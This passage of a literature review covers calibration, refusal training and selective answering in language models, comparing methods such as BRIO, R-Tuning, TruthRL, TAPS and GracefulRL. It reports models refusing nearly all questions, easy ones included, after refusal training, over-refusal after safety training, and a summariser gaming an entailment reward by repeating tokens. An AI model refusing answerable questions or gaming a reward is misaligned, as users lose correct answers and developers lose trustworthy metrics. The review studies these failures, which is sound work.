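Zhao and colleagues note that XSUM's reference summaries sometimes contain information that is not in the article. A candidate that guesses the same detail scores higher than one that stays with the article, even though the model had no way of knowing it. This rewards the habit of inventing specifics that Kang and colleagues traced to unfamiliar training answers.

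Wu and colleagues also trained a model with COMET, a metric that compares each translation with a reference, in place of CometKiwi. This raised the model's COMET score by 0.8 points, whereas training with CometKiwi raised it by 1.2 points. They suggest that a reference-based score marks down good translations that are worded differently from the reference.

An alternative is to rank candidates by their similarity to each other. *BRIDO* (2025) does this with BRIO's loss, giving the highest rank to the summaries most similar to the other candidates, to reduce invented content. This should work if invented details vary between candidates. Like the agreement-based labels in R-Tuning-U, it would reward a mistake that the model makes every time.

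Human preferences don't depend on a reference, but they combine accuracy with style, length and coverage. In the SLiC-HF study, raters also marked whether each summary was consistent with the post, and they accepted 96.6% of the SLiC-HF summaries, 94.9% of those from SFT and 94.2% of the references. With three raters for each of about 100 posts, the gap between SLiC-HF and SFT is about five judgements out of 300, so SLiC-HF's large lead in preference must come mostly from something other than accuracy.

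The rank loss accepts any ordering, so a developer could fact-check the candidates and rank them by accuracy instead. *What are the Desired Characteristics of Calibration Sets?* (2023) partly does this for scientific summaries by treating relevance and faithfulness to the source as separate targets. Ranking by accuracy would teach the model which of its candidates is the most accurate, but the loss still favors one candidate in every pair. If all 15 candidates are false, it raises the probability of the least false one and does not teach the model to refuse.

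## Measurements of answer probabilities after fine-tuning

SLiC trains the order of a model's outputs and leaves their absolute probabilities free. Only measurement can show whether those probabilities match correctness afterwards, and the result depends on which probability a study measures:

- A token probability belongs to one token, given the text before it.
- A sequence probability belongs to one exact string.
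- An answer probability belongs to a meaning and is the total for all strings that express it. On multiple-choice tests, researchers usually take the probability of one letter and divide it by the total for all the letters.

The same model can have very low calibration error on whole outputs and very high error on individual tokens. *On Uncertainty Calibration and Selective Generation in Probabilistic Neural Summarization* (Zablotskaia, Phan and colleagues, 2023) reports both for T5, a Google language model, after ordinary fine-tuning on summaries. On XSUM, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.0027 for whole summaries and 0.589 for tokens.

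The low figure is misleading because a summary counted as correct only if it was identical to the reference. This hardly ever happens, and the probability of any exact summary is also close to zero, so the two numbers agree regardless of the summary's quality. The token figure is too high, because a good synonym counts as a mistake if the reference uses another word. The study compared ways of averaging several versions of a model and did not test SLiC.

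### Probabilities after SLiC-type training

The most direct test of calibration after this kind of training is the BRIO test mentioned earlier, where a token is correct only if it matches the reference and confidence is the average token probability. Liu and colleagues also report results on XSUM.

| | Average confidence | Tokens counted as correct | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail, before (BART) | 73.7% | 37.1% | 0.41 |
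| CNN/DailyMail, after BRIO | 66.5% | 42.7% | 0.27 |
| XSUM, before (PEGASUS) | 69.9% | 46.9% | 0.24 |
| XSUM, after BRIO | 58.8% | 47.4% | 0.14 |

On XSUM, confidence fell by 11 points while the share of correct tokens rose by less than one point, so nearly all of the improvement came from lower confidence. BRIO moves probability from the single reference to several good candidates, which plausibly makes the model less certain about each word. Temperature scaling, which divides all scores by a constant before the softmax, also lowers confidence and might have worked as well, but the comparison doesn't include it. The models were still overconfident after BRIO.

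Zablotskaia, Khalman and colleagues (2023), in *Calibrating Likelihoods towards Consistency in Summarization Models*, kept SLiC's rank loss but ranked candidate summaries by factual consistency. They scored consistency by entailment probability, a second model's estimate of how likely the article is to imply the summary. They trained a T5 model with 500 million parameters on five summarisation datasets.

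At the strongest training setting, the rank correlation between a summary's log-probability and its entailment score rose from 0.16 to 0.31. The correlation covers summaries of different articles, so training on comparisons between summaries of the same article also improved the ranking across articles, as in the translation experiments by Wu and colleagues. But a correlation of 0.31 is still weak and measures only ranking, and the study does not report calibration error.

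The summaries themselves improved more clearly. On 100 XSUM articles, human raters judged 85% of the new summaries fully supported by the article, compared with 67% before this training and 60% of the references. Because so many references are not fully supported, similarity to them is a poor guide to accuracy. Ordinary SLiC raised the average entailment score on XSUM from 48.5% to 51.9%. Ranking by entailment raised it to 80.0%, but ROUGE-1, which measures similarity to the references, fell from 44.0 to 38.2.

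The model also exploited the entailment score, which tends to be higher for longer summaries. On CNN/DailyMail, the share of repeated tokens rose from 2.7% to 15.7%. Adding a length penalty reduced this share to 6.1%.

No published study appears to have measured whether SLiC-type training makes answer probabilities match correctness in modern instruction-tuned models. The BRIO result concerns tokens, the entailment result concerns ranking, and both come from small summarisation models. Zablotskaia and colleagues list instruction-tuned models as future work.

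### What preference training does to answer probabilities

There is more evidence on preference training in general. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) plotted the model's confidence in the letters A to D against its accuracy on part of MMLU. The pretrained model was close to perfectly calibrated, but its calibration was much worse after post-training. Post-training combined several methods, so the plot can't show which of them made calibration worse.

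Nakkiran and colleagues tested instruction-tuned models on open questions rather than multiple-choice ones, and grouped the sampled answers by meaning. The models were not reliably calibrated, whether they answered with a word, a sentence or step-by-step reasoning.

*Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (Xiao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) attributes the problem to preference collapse. If 70% of people prefer one response to another, a model that reflected their preferences would favour it 70% of the time, but preference training tends to raise that share well above 70%. Xiao and colleagues argue that the effect carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts nearly all its probability on one letter, whether or not that answer is correct.

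They tried to repair four such models with 3,000 questions from MMLU, OpenBookQA and MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions. Their main method, calibration-aware fine-tuning (CFT), trains the model to output the correct letter. A second method, RCFT, also trains on the text of the question and adds a calibration penalty. Before each round of training, RCFT sorts the questions into bins by the model's confidence and measures the accuracy in each bin. If the model is right on 70% of the questions in the top bin, the target probability for its chosen letter on those questions is 0.7. The penalty is the squared difference between the model's probability and the target.

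The table shows results on 2,000 test questions from the same three datasets. Temperature scaling leaves accuracy unchanged because it never changes which letter is most probable.

| In % | ECE, original | ECE, temperature scaling | ECE, CFT | ECE, RCFT | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, CFT | Accuracy, RCFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Tulu | 19.5 | 11.3 | 2.4 | 9.0 | 62.3 | 64.1 | 83.4 |
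| Vicuna 7B | 14.2 | 6.0 | 3.8 | 4.7 | 43.4 | 44.8 | 60.2 |
| Olmo 2 7B | 15.6 | 6.7 | 5.4 | 9.9 | 62.1 | 66.1 | 85.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 20.1 | 8.0 | 6.5 | 9.8 | 63.3 | 65.1 | 83.0 |

CFT as tested here is ordinary SFT on the correct answer letter. Xiao and colleagues left out the calibration term because they found that adding one made little difference. The method's success agrees with the theory, since cross-entropy on a single letter is a proper scoring rule for the answer probability.

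CFT's lead over temperature scaling depends partly on the measure. The ECE in the table covers only the probability of the letter the model chose, while class-wise ECE covers the probabilities of all four letters. Temperature scaling had the lower class-wise ECE on all four models (3.4% against 5.8% for Llama). On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions that none of the methods used for training, CFT and temperature scaling each had the lower ordinary ECE on two models.

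A single constant per model removed between 42% and 60% of the ECE on the three training datasets, which suggests that much of the damage is general overconfidence. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) supports this. It uses a pretrained model to correct the confidence of a post-trained one, without labelled answers. On MedMCQA, this lowered the ECE of a Llama 3.1 8B model trained with SFT and DPO from 25.2% to 5.4%. Small pretrained models could also correct a much larger one. Correction with Gemma 3 12B lowered GPT-4o's ECE from 21.2% to 7.0%.

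RCFT's large gains in accuracy did not carry over to new questions. Llama's accuracy rose 21 points on the three training datasets but only 2 on ARC-Challenge, about the same as with CFT. When Xiao and colleagues trained on RCFT's calibration penalty alone, the model drifted towards random guessing, with almost no calibration error but only 25% accuracy.

They explain RCFT's higher ECE with a theory that models above a certain accuracy can't be perfectly calibrated. This is true by definition, because they define that threshold as the highest accuracy a perfectly calibrated model can reach. The theory does not rule out correcting the probabilities afterwards, since even a constant confidence of 0.83 would give a model with 83% accuracy an ECE of zero.

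Chat quality changed little. GPT-4 chose the response from after CFT over the one from before it between 46% and 62% of the time, depending on the model. Xiao and colleagues do not report AUROC, so it is unclear whether CFT also made confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

### Confidence scores during ordinary fine-tuning

CFT trained and tested models on single letters, whereas *Confident in a Confidence Score* (April 2026) examined how ordinary SFT affects confidence in longer outputs. It fine-tuned six models, from BART to Qwen 2.5 14B, on translation, questions about supplied passages (SQuAD) and school mathematics (GSM8K). For each model and task, it computed 12 confidence scores from token probabilities, repeated samples or both, giving 216 combinations of model, task and score.

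The study measured each score by its prediction-rejection ratio (PRR). The evaluator discards outputs one by one, starting with the least confident, and tracks the average quality of the rest. If $A$ is the area under the resulting curve, then

$$\mathrm{PRR}=\frac{A_{\text{confidence}}-A_{\text{random}}}{A_{\text{perfect}}-A_{\text{random}}}$$

A PRR of 1 means that the score ranks outputs for discarding in exactly the right order, and 0 means that it does no better than chance. The study calls this calibration, but PRR measures discrimination because it depends only on order.

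After SFT, PRR was lower in 112 combinations (significantly in 43) and higher in 104 (significantly in 47). The study concludes that the effect of fine-tuning is unpredictable and that developers should retest any confidence score after SFT.

The advice is sound, but the even split may be partly an artefact. Token entropy is high when a model is uncertain, so it has to be reversed before it can serve as a confidence score. In the published results, the changes for entropy are nearly equal and opposite to those for average token probability. For BART on SQuAD, PRR changed by $-0.638$ with entropy and $+0.626$ with probability. In a separate test on TruthfulQA, the original Qwen model's AUROCs were 0.317 and 0.687 respectively, which add up to about 1. We would expect both patterns if the study had treated high entropy as high confidence. A real improvement would then be counted once as an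 improvement and once as a decline, pushing the totals towards an even split.

Average token probability doesn't have this problem. Its PRR rose in 13 of the 18 combinations of model and task, and four of the five declines were in mathematics. These comparisons are still rough, because a model that has not yet learned a task may not attempt it properly. Between the first and last epochs of training, the 12 scores got worse in 110 of the 216 combinations of score, model and task, but only two of these declines were significant.

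The study found that confidence, measured as average token log-probability, kept rising during training whether or not the outputs improved. When Llama 3.1 8B trained on SQuAD, confidence rose without quality in 45% of the changes from one epoch to the next, and both rose in only 8%. Confidence was also slightly higher for outputs that resembled the training data. This agrees with what Guo and colleagues found in image classifiers.

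On TruthfulQA, average token probability was of little use after fine-tuning. Its AUROC (0.5 is chance) ranged from 0.47 to 0.64 across the six models.

### A task with one yes-or-no decision

Schwager, Münker and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Token Probabilities as Confidence Estimators in Human Behavior Simulations*, obtained a much better result with ordinary SFT in November 2026. Their models predicted whether a reader of RTL.lu, a news site in Luxembourg, would like or dislike a comment. The prompt showed between 3 and 72 of the reader's earlier reactions, and the model answered 1 for a like or 0 for a dislike. The confidence in a like was

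$$c=\frac{p(1)}{p(0)+p(1)}$$

Two Ministral 3 models were trained for one epoch on 57,185 cases and tested on 13,759 cases from other readers. The baseline in the first row uses the share of likes among a reader's earlier reactions.

| | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of earlier likes | 59.0% | 0.0642 | 0.248 | 65.8% | 63.5% |
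| 3B, original | 49.1% | 0.1650 | 0.281 | 66.3% | 64.8% |
| 3B, fine-tuned | 70.9% | 0.0087 | 0.188 | 73.0% | 64.3% |
| 8B, original | 53.6% | 0.2004 | 0.294 | 74.9% | 72.0% |
| 8B, fine-tuned | 75.8% | 0.0056 | 0.162 | 78.3% | 66.2% |

About 61% of reactions in the dataset were likes, so always predicting a 0.61 probability of a like would also bring the ECE near zero. But the Brier score would be about 0.238, much worse than the fine-tuned 8B model's 0.162. The gap between the 8B model's confidence when right and when wrong also grew from 3 points to 12, so fine-tuning improved discrimination as well as calibration.

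Before fine-tuning, the larger model was more accurate than the smaller one but worse calibrated, and both were less accurate and worse calibrated than the simple baseline. When the prompt included more of a reader's history, the original 8B model became more accurate but less confident. After fine-tuning, adding more history made it both more accurate and more confident.

This result does not contradict the April study, which measured ranking on mostly longer outputs. It also provides little evidence about factual knowledge, because the right answer was what a reader did and the test data closely resembled the training data. Schwager and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to other models or to free text.

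### Why free text is harder

In the like-prediction task, two tokens cover every possible answer. Each training example shows which one was right, and the loss on that token directly rewards an accurate probability. In free text, the probability of a string no longer corresponds to the probability that its content is true.

One reason is that an answer's probability is split among its wordings, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris". Suppose a model gives three wordings of an answer probabilities of 0.30, 0.25 and 0.15, for a total of 0.70. Fine-tuning on short replies might change these to 0.68, 0.01 and 0.01. The preferred wording is now more than twice as probable, but the model's confidence in the answer is still 0.70. Such changes could explain part of the upward drift in the April study, since SFT teaches a model the style of its training data along with the content.

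Sequence probability also falls as answers get longer. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a 20-token answer has a sequence probability of 0.12 and a 50-token answer 0.005, even if both are true and the model's uncertainty is only about wording. Correcting for length can hide uncertainty about facts. If a model gives the date in a 20-token sentence a probability of 0.3 and every other token 0.99, the sequence probability is 0.25, but the length-corrected value, its 20th root, is 0.93. The date determines whether the sentence is true but has little effect on the corrected value.

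Grouping sampled answers by meaning solves the wording problem for short answers, but a long answer with several claims has no single meaning to group by. The yes-or-no judgement that Kapoor and colleagues trained avoids both problems because it turns confidence in free text back into a choice between two tokens.

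## Comparisons with confidence estimates made outside the model

Refusal-aware tuning teaches the model when to decline. Selective answering instead has the model answer every question. An outside estimator scores each answer, and the software withholds any that score below a threshold. Developers can change this threshold without retraining the model, so training a model to refuse is hard to justify unless it does better than selective answering at the same coverage.

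### Semantic entropy and correctness probes

The simplest confidence estimate made outside the model is the average log-probability of the answer's tokens. Another is P(True), the probability the model assigns to "True" when it is shown its own answer and asked whether the answer is true. Two stronger estimates use repeated samples or the model's internal activations.

Semantic entropy measures how much a model's answers vary in meaning. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, developed it to detect confabulations, which are arbitrary wrong answers. The software samples several answers, groups those that mean the same thing and computes

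$$H=-\sum_c p_c\log p_c$$

where $p_c$ is the share of samples in group $c$. If seven of ten samples name Paris, two Lyon and one Marseille, the entropy is 0.80, however the model words them. Like the entropy labels in R-Tuning-U, semantic entropy can't detect a mistake that the model makes every time.

Semantic entropy takes more compute because it requires extra samples. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) estimates it with Bayesian statistics and achieves the same performance with 41% fewer samples on average.

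A correctness probe is a small classifier that takes a model's hidden states, the vectors the model computes while processing text, and predicts whether an answer is right. Training the probe leaves the model unchanged. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024) applies probes to the exact answer within a longer response, such as the word "Paris" in a sentence, and to the tokens just before and after it. A probe adds very little computation per answer, but training it requires answers labelled right or wrong, and using it requires access to the hidden states.

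*Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) combines the two ideas by training a probe to predict semantic entropy from a single response. These probes generalized better to new tasks than correctness probes did, but with Llama 2 7B they were less accurate than methods that required ten times as much computation.

### R-Tuning at equal coverage

Zhang and colleagues (October 2026) compared trained refusals with selective answering and proposed a two-stage method called TAPS ("Train for Accuracy, then Post-hoc Select"). The first stage is reinforcement learning with a reward of $+1$ for a right answer and $-1$ for anything else. The second adds an outside estimator and a threshold.

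The experiments used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the reasoning model Qwen3-8B on three sets of short factual questions (Natural Questions, TriviaQA and PopQA). All methods used the same starting models and training questions. Semantic entropy was computed from ten samples per question. The probe was a logistic regression on the hidden state at the last token of the response, fitted separately for each model.

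They compared risks at matched coverage, which for R-Tuning ranged from 15% to 74%. The table shows average risk over the nine combinations of model and question set.

| Method, at R-Tuning's coverage | Average risk |
|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 28.98% |
| Original model, semantic entropy | 23.61% |
| Original model, probe | 24.77% |
| TAPS, semantic entropy | 22.83% |
| TAPS, probe | 20.86% |

Semantic entropy, applied to the original model without fine-tuning, had a lower risk than R-Tuning in all nine combinations. TAPS with a probe did better than R-Tuning in eight. These results support the earlier suspicion that keeping a model's most confident answers works better than R-Tuning's refusals.

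The test leaves out part of R-Tuning, because Zhang and colleagues treated "I am unsure" as a refusal and ignored the probability of "sure", which the original study used to rank answers. R-Tuning also trains on reference answers that the model may not know, so some of its higher risk could come from worse answers.

### Better answers or better refusals

To separate these two causes, Zhang and colleagues compare each trained model with its starting model. Let $c$ be the coverage and $r_0$ the starting model's risk when it answers everything. The risk after training is then

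$$r(c)=\frac{r_0}{c}-G_{\text{ans}}-\frac{1-c}{c}\,G_{\text{dis}}$$

$G_{\text{ans}}$ is the net number of answers that training improved (wrong answers it corrected minus right answers it made wrong), divided by the number of questions answered. $G_{\text{dis}}$ is the share of refused questions that the starting model had answered wrongly.

Suppose the starting model gets 400 of 1,000 questions wrong. After training, it refuses 300 questions, 255 of which it used to get wrong, and corrects a net 35 of its other answers. That leaves $400-255-35=110$ errors among 700 answers, a risk of 15.7%. $G_{\text{dis}}$ is 85% and $G_{\text{ans}}$ is 5%. If the model refused the same questions but its other answers did not improve, the risk would be 20.7%.

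Selective answering doesn't change the answers, so its $G_{\text{ans}}$ is zero. This makes it possible to check whether a model trained to refuse is better at choosing which questions to refuse.

### TruthRL

The strongest competing method in the study was TruthRL (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which uses reinforcement learning with a reward of $+1$ for a right answer, 0 for a refusal and $-1$ for a wrong answer.

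TruthRL uses an algorithm called GRPO, which samples a group of responses to each question and compares their rewards. The advantage of response $i$ is

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

and training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely. A refusal has a positive advantage when the group's mean reward is negative, meaning that it contains more wrong answers than right ones. If refusals also earned $-1$, a group of only refusals and wrong answers would have equal rewards, and the model would learn nothing from it.

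Wei and colleagues trained on CRAG, a factual question-answering benchmark, and tested on CRAG and three other datasets. The table shows averages for Llama 3.1 8B without retrieved documents. Coverage and risk can be calculated from the shares of right and wrong answers.

| In % | Right | Wrong | Coverage | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 32.1 | 53.1 | 85.2 | 62.3 |
| R-Tuning | 19.9 | 33.5 | 53.4 | 62.7 |
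| Reinforcement learning, refusals earn $-1$ | 36.7 | 63.3 | 100 | 63.3 |
| TruthRL | 31.0 | 20.5 | 51.5 | 39.8 |

TruthRL and R-Tuning answered about the same share of questions, but TruthRL's risk was 23 points lower. R-Tuning refused nearly half of the questions, yet its risk was no lower than the prompted model's. This version of R-Tuning labeled a question "I don't know" only if all 256 sampled answers were wrong.

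In tests by Zhang and colleagues, TruthRL chose which questions to refuse about as well as semantic entropy, the best of the three outside estimators. The starting model had wrongly answered 84.29% of the questions TruthRL refused. At the same coverage, the figure was 84.64% for semantic entropy, 74.84% for P(True) and 59.47% for average log-probability. Comparing TruthRL only with a weak estimator would therefore make it seem much better at choosing refusals.

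TruthRL's advantage over semantic entropy came from better answers, which lowered its risk by about 5 points on average. The measure may slightly understate the quality of TruthRL's refusals, because it counts a refusal as a mistake if the model would have answered correctly before training, even if it would now answer wrongly.

TAPS removes most of this advantage by also training the answers. The next table gives average risk at TruthRL's coverage for three versions with different refusal rewards.

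| Refusal reward | TruthRL | Original model, semantic entropy | TAPS, semantic entropy | TAPS, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $-0.5$ | 27.33% | 30.97% | 26.97% | 25.88% |
| 0 | 26.93% | 31.29% | 27.39% | 26.04% |
| $+0.5$ | 28.08% | 31.40% | 27.46% | 25.95% |

TAPS with a probe had lower risk than TruthRL in 17 of 27 comparisons, and its risk was 1.5 points lower on average across all 27. This average advantage came entirely from Qwen3-8B, where its risk was 5 points lower. On the two instruction-tuned models, TruthRL had slightly lower risk, by 0.3 points compared with the probe and 0.9 points compared with semantic entropy.

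Training for accuracy raised the share of correct answers by 2.4 to 5.9 percentage points, but it could weaken the model's own confidence signals. For Llama, the AUROC of log-probability, P(True) and semantic entropy often fell substantially. The probe was more stable, probably because Zhang and colleagues refitted it after training. In 28 of 36 combinations of model, question set and estimator, the gain in accuracy outweighed any loss in how well confidence ranked the answers, and the area under the risk-coverage curve improved.

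The two approaches can also be combined. Zhang and colleagues applied a probe to TruthRL's answers on Qwen3-8B. The combination matched and sometimes beat TAPS at low coverage on Natural Questions and PopQA, but TAPS did better near TruthRL's normal coverage. An outside estimator can only remove more of TruthRL's answers, because a refusal leaves no answer to restore.

### Why the refusal reward barely changed coverage

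In theory, the refusal reward $r$ sets the answering threshold at $(1+r)/2$. The three versions of TruthRL should therefore have thresholds of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, and the last should answer the fewest questions. In eight of the nine combinations of model and dataset, coverage differed by less than 5 percentage points among the three versions. In the ninth, Llama on PopQA, coverage rose from 38% to 46% as the refusal reward increased, when it should have fallen.

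In theory, a model trained with a refusal reward of $+0.5$ should answer only when its chance of being right is above 0.75, so its risk should be below 25%. But TruthRL's risk with this reward was above 25% in six of the nine combinations.

With Qwen2.5, Zhang and colleagues also tried rewards for not answering that were close to the reward for a wrong answer. At $-1$, the model answered nearly everything. At $-0.9$, coverage dropped abruptly, although the theoretical confidence threshold for answering is only 0.05. Raising the reward further had little effect.

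GRPO's division by the standard deviation probably explains this. These experiments sampled five responses per question. Suppose one is a refusal and the other four are wrong, each with a reward of $-1$. With a refusal reward of $+0.5$, the mean is $-0.7$ and the standard deviation is 0.6, so the refusal's advantage is $1.2/0.6=2$. With a refusal reward of $-0.9$, the mean is $-0.98$ and the standard deviation is 0.04, so the advantage is again $0.08/0.04=2$. At $-1$, all five rewards are equal and the advantage is zero. On questions where every answer is wrong, any refusal reward above $-1$ therefore gives the same push towards refusing.

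*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for models that rarely answer. If a group contains one answer and otherwise only refusals, the size of the answer's advantage doesn't depend on the penalty for errors. A right answer then pushes the model towards answering as strongly as a wrong one pushes it away, so the learned threshold is one half whatever the penalty.

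The reward did affect the refusal rate in the original TruthRL study. On CRAG with retrieved documents, Llama refused 15% of questions with a refusal reward of $-0.5$, 24% with 0 and 34% with $+0.5$. The two studies used different questions and training settings, and neither shows which difference explains the differing results.

### How refusal training can collapse

Che and colleagues also explain a worse failure, in which the model ends up refusing almost everything. Their reward is $+1$ for a right answer, $-\lambda$ for a wrong one and 0 for a refusal. A penalty on the KL divergence from the starting model is supposed to prevent extreme changes.

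Let $a$ be the probability that the model answers a question, $v$ the log-odds of answering, and $v_0$ their starting value. If an answer is right with probability $p$, the gradient on $v$ is

$$a(1-a)\,\bigl[(1+\lambda)p-\lambda-\beta(v-v_0)\bigr]$$

where $\beta$ is the strength of the KL penalty. The first two terms in the brackets come from the reward, and the last pulls the model back to its starting state. Both effects are multiplied by $a(1-a)$, which is 0.25 when the model answers half the time but only about 0.001 when it answers one time in a thousand. As the model stops answering, it loses the reward signal and the safeguard together.

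This can make a model refuse easy questions too, because it uses the same weights for all questions instead of learning about each one separately. In one simulation, $\lambda$ was 4.5, so the ideal threshold was 0.82. The model had a 90% chance of being right on half the questions and a 20% chance on the rest. Answering gained 0.45 points on average on an easy question but lost 3.4 on a hard one. The larger losses on hard questions had more effect on the shared weights, so the model learned to refuse both kinds. Its average reward rose towards zero during training, so the training curve appeared to show improvement.

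Che and colleagues confirmed this with Qwen2.5-1.5B on TriviaQA and PopQA. In all three runs, the median probability of answering on 500 questions that the model answered well fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten training steps. When forced to answer, the model still got 94% to 97% of these questions right. In a control experiment without the reward signal from hard questions, the median stayed at 1.000. A single run with a 7B model also collapsed within ten steps and recovered only after more than 6,000 steps.

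Collapse can occur only if answering every question loses points on average, and Che and colleagues chose their training questions to meet this condition. TruthRL penalizes errors less, which makes the condition harder to meet, so its success doesn't contradict their theory. Che and colleagues also restricted the model's first token to "answer" or "refuse" and did not test refusals in free text.

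Their remedy is to make the model answer every question during training while it learns a separate confidence score, and to apply a threshold to that score only in use. The reward combines points for correctness with a Brier penalty, as in RLCR, but gives correctness twice the weight. For the 1.5B model, coverage rose from 47% to about 80% and accuracy from 43% to 69%. The confidence score came from a linear probe on the hidden state, so the method closely resembles selective answering.

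### Training refusals without collapse

*UCPO* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) kept refusals in training but changed how GRPO compares them. When a wrong answer earned 0, a right answer earned 1 and a refusal earned a fixed reward of 0.5 or more, Llama 3.1 8B learned to refuse every mathematics problem. Qwen3-8B, which solved most of the problems, hardly refused any.

UCPO compares right and wrong answers only with each other. It then gives each refusal a multiple $\gamma$ of the advantage of a right answer:

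$$\gamma=\frac{P_w}{P_u+P_w}(1-P_u)-\frac{P_r}{P_r+P_w}P_u$$

Here $P_r$, $P_w$ and $P_u$ are the shares of right answers, wrong answers and refusals in the group. $\gamma$ is 0.42 if two of eight responses are right, four are wrong and two are refusals. It falls to 0.04 if five are right and one is wrong, so refusing gains almost nothing.

On mathematics, UCPO raised Llama's accuracy on answered questions from 19% to 28% without a collapse. It did poorly on the factual questions that Zhang and colleagues used, with an average risk of 32.0%, compared with 24.6% for semantic entropy on the original model and 22.6% for TAPS with a probe. On PopQA, 61% of its answers were wrong with Qwen2.5 and 72% with Qwen3. One possible reason is that UCPO discards groups without both a right and a wrong answer, so the model learns nothing from questions it always gets wrong.

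Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, replaced the expected reward with a different objective. Their method, GracefulRL, lets a developer choose a caution level $c$ between 0 and 1, and maximises

$$(1-c)\log p_S+c\log(1-p_E)$$

for each question, where $p_S$ is the probability of success and $p_E$ the probability of an error. The logarithm keeps the training signal strong when success is rare. Suppose one of 32 responses is right, the other 31 are refusals, and $c=0.4$. Under an ordinary reward, the right answer earns 1 and each refusal 0.4. GracefulRL gives the right answer a weight of 0.6125 and each refusal 0.0125, or 49 times less, before a smoothing constant that narrows the gap.

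The objective also changes the best policy. If a model's answers to a question are right with a fixed probability $p$, the objective is highest when it answers with probability

$$a=\min\left(1,\;\frac{1-c}{1-p}\right)$$

The model should always answer when $p$ is at least $c$, as it would under a reward of 1 for success, $c$ for a refusal and 0 for an error. When $p$ is below $c$, it should refuse only some of the time. With $c=0.8$ and $p=0.2$, it would still answer 25% of the time, which keeps its error rate on that question at 20%.

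Arora and colleagues trained one Qwen3-4B model at five caution levels, each with its own instruction in the prompt. On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, the share of problems answered wrongly fell from 79.1% with the least cautious instruction to 8.9% with the most cautious, while the success rate fell by only 3.1 points. Assuming the model almost never refused at the lowest level, it answered about 27% of the problems at the highest and got a third of those wrong. Changing the prompt thus gave much more control over how many problems the model answered than changing TruthRL's reward did.

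At the same error rate, GracefulRL also solved more problems than RLCR with a confidence threshold, which is evidence for training models to refuse. But RLCR was a fairly weak baseline. The smaller RLCR model gave only three different confidence values, and the larger one's accuracy on AIME declined after about 400 training steps. The study did not compare GracefulRL with semantic entropy or a correctness probe, and its training tasks were mathematics and games.

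### When trained refusals are useful

A model that has learned to refuse needs only one pass and no separate estimator. This takes clearly less compute than semantic entropy with ten extra samples, though not clearly less than a probe. Unlike a probe, it also works for users who can't read the model's hidden states.

Trained refusals can also suit the situation better, because the model can explain what it is missing. Some of the GracefulRL model's refusals, for example, mentioned a theorem it could not recall or a mistake in its reasoning. A filter can only replace an answer with a standard message, unless another model rewrites it.

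In tasks with several steps, a model may also need to choose a safe action instead of just withholding a final answer. Arora and colleagues tested this with Minesweeper, where stopping early avoids a mine but leaves the puzzle unsolved. With $c=0.5$, GracefulRL won 77.4% of games and hit a mine in 6.0%, compared with 67.4% and 17.0% after training without a reward for stopping safely. An ordinary policy-gradient method with the same reward for stopping never won a game.

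One weakness of outside estimators is that a threshold fitted to one set of questions may not suit another. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* trained a separate adapter to judge answers by Qwen3-14B. On TriviaQA, the adapter reached 30.9% coverage with 14.5% risk, compared with 20.2% coverage and 23.0% risk for a calibrated P(True) filter. On Natural Questions, which the adapter had not trained on, it scored below a policy of refusing everything. Four versions of reinforcement learning for refusals did worse than the adapter on both datasets, but they trained on only a quarter as many questions.

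The TAPS results come from models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and short factual questions with a single answer, so they may not apply to larger models, long answers or agents. Each probe's training questions also came from the same dataset as its test questions. Zhang and colleagues matched coverage on the test questions, whereas a developer would have to choose the threshold in advance. Grading errors are a smaller concern, since the automatic judge agreed with people on 91% of 300 checked outputs and nearly all its mistakes were correct answers it rejected.

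## Tests of general capability and unfamiliar tasks

Training a model to refuse can make it withhold correct answers. Models trained with CRaFT, for example, gave fewer correct answers than models trained with plain refusal labels. The training can also lower scores on unrelated tasks, and on new kinds of question the model may fail to refuse when it should or refuse when it shouldn't. Results so far on these last two problems are mixed. Recall Rewrite barely changed scores in code and mathematics, but CalibSFT, which trained only on mathematics, made stated confidence worse at ranking answers to trivia questions.

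### Knowledge refusals and safety refusals in sequence

Developers usually want a model to refuse both questions it can't answer and requests it shouldn't fulfil. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, tested whether the order of training matters. They used CRaFT for knowledge refusals and FalseReject for safety refusals. FalseReject teaches a model to refuse harmful requests but answer harmless ones that look harmful. They fine-tuned three models on each dataset alone, on one after the other in both orders, and on a shuffled mixture. Each cell shows accuracy on MMLU, then on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics.

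| MMLU / GSM8K, in % | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 62.9 / 65.5 | 69.0 / 62.6 | 71.2 / 47.6 |
| Knowledge only | 65.5 / 42.3 | 70.8 / 37.5 | 65.2 / 45.2 |
| Safety only | 57.4 / 50.3 | 67.5 / 71.1 | 56.7 / 50.9 |
| Knowledge, then safety | 61.8 / 66.6 | 70.5 / 70.1 | 69.6 / 51.8 |
| Safety, then knowledge | 46.6 / 35.3 | 61.5 / 60.2 | 60.3 / 45.3 |
| Mixture | 55.4 / 52.3 | 64.3 / 61.6 | 62.5 / 46.3 |

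Training safety first and knowledge second lowered MMLU accuracy by 8 to 16 points. It also lowered GSM8K scores by 30 points for Llama and about 2 points for the other two models. With the reverse order, MMLU accuracy stayed within 2 points of the original and GSM8K scores rose for all three models. These scores don't separate refused problems from wrong answers, so some of the losses may come from over-refusal rather than weaker mathematics.

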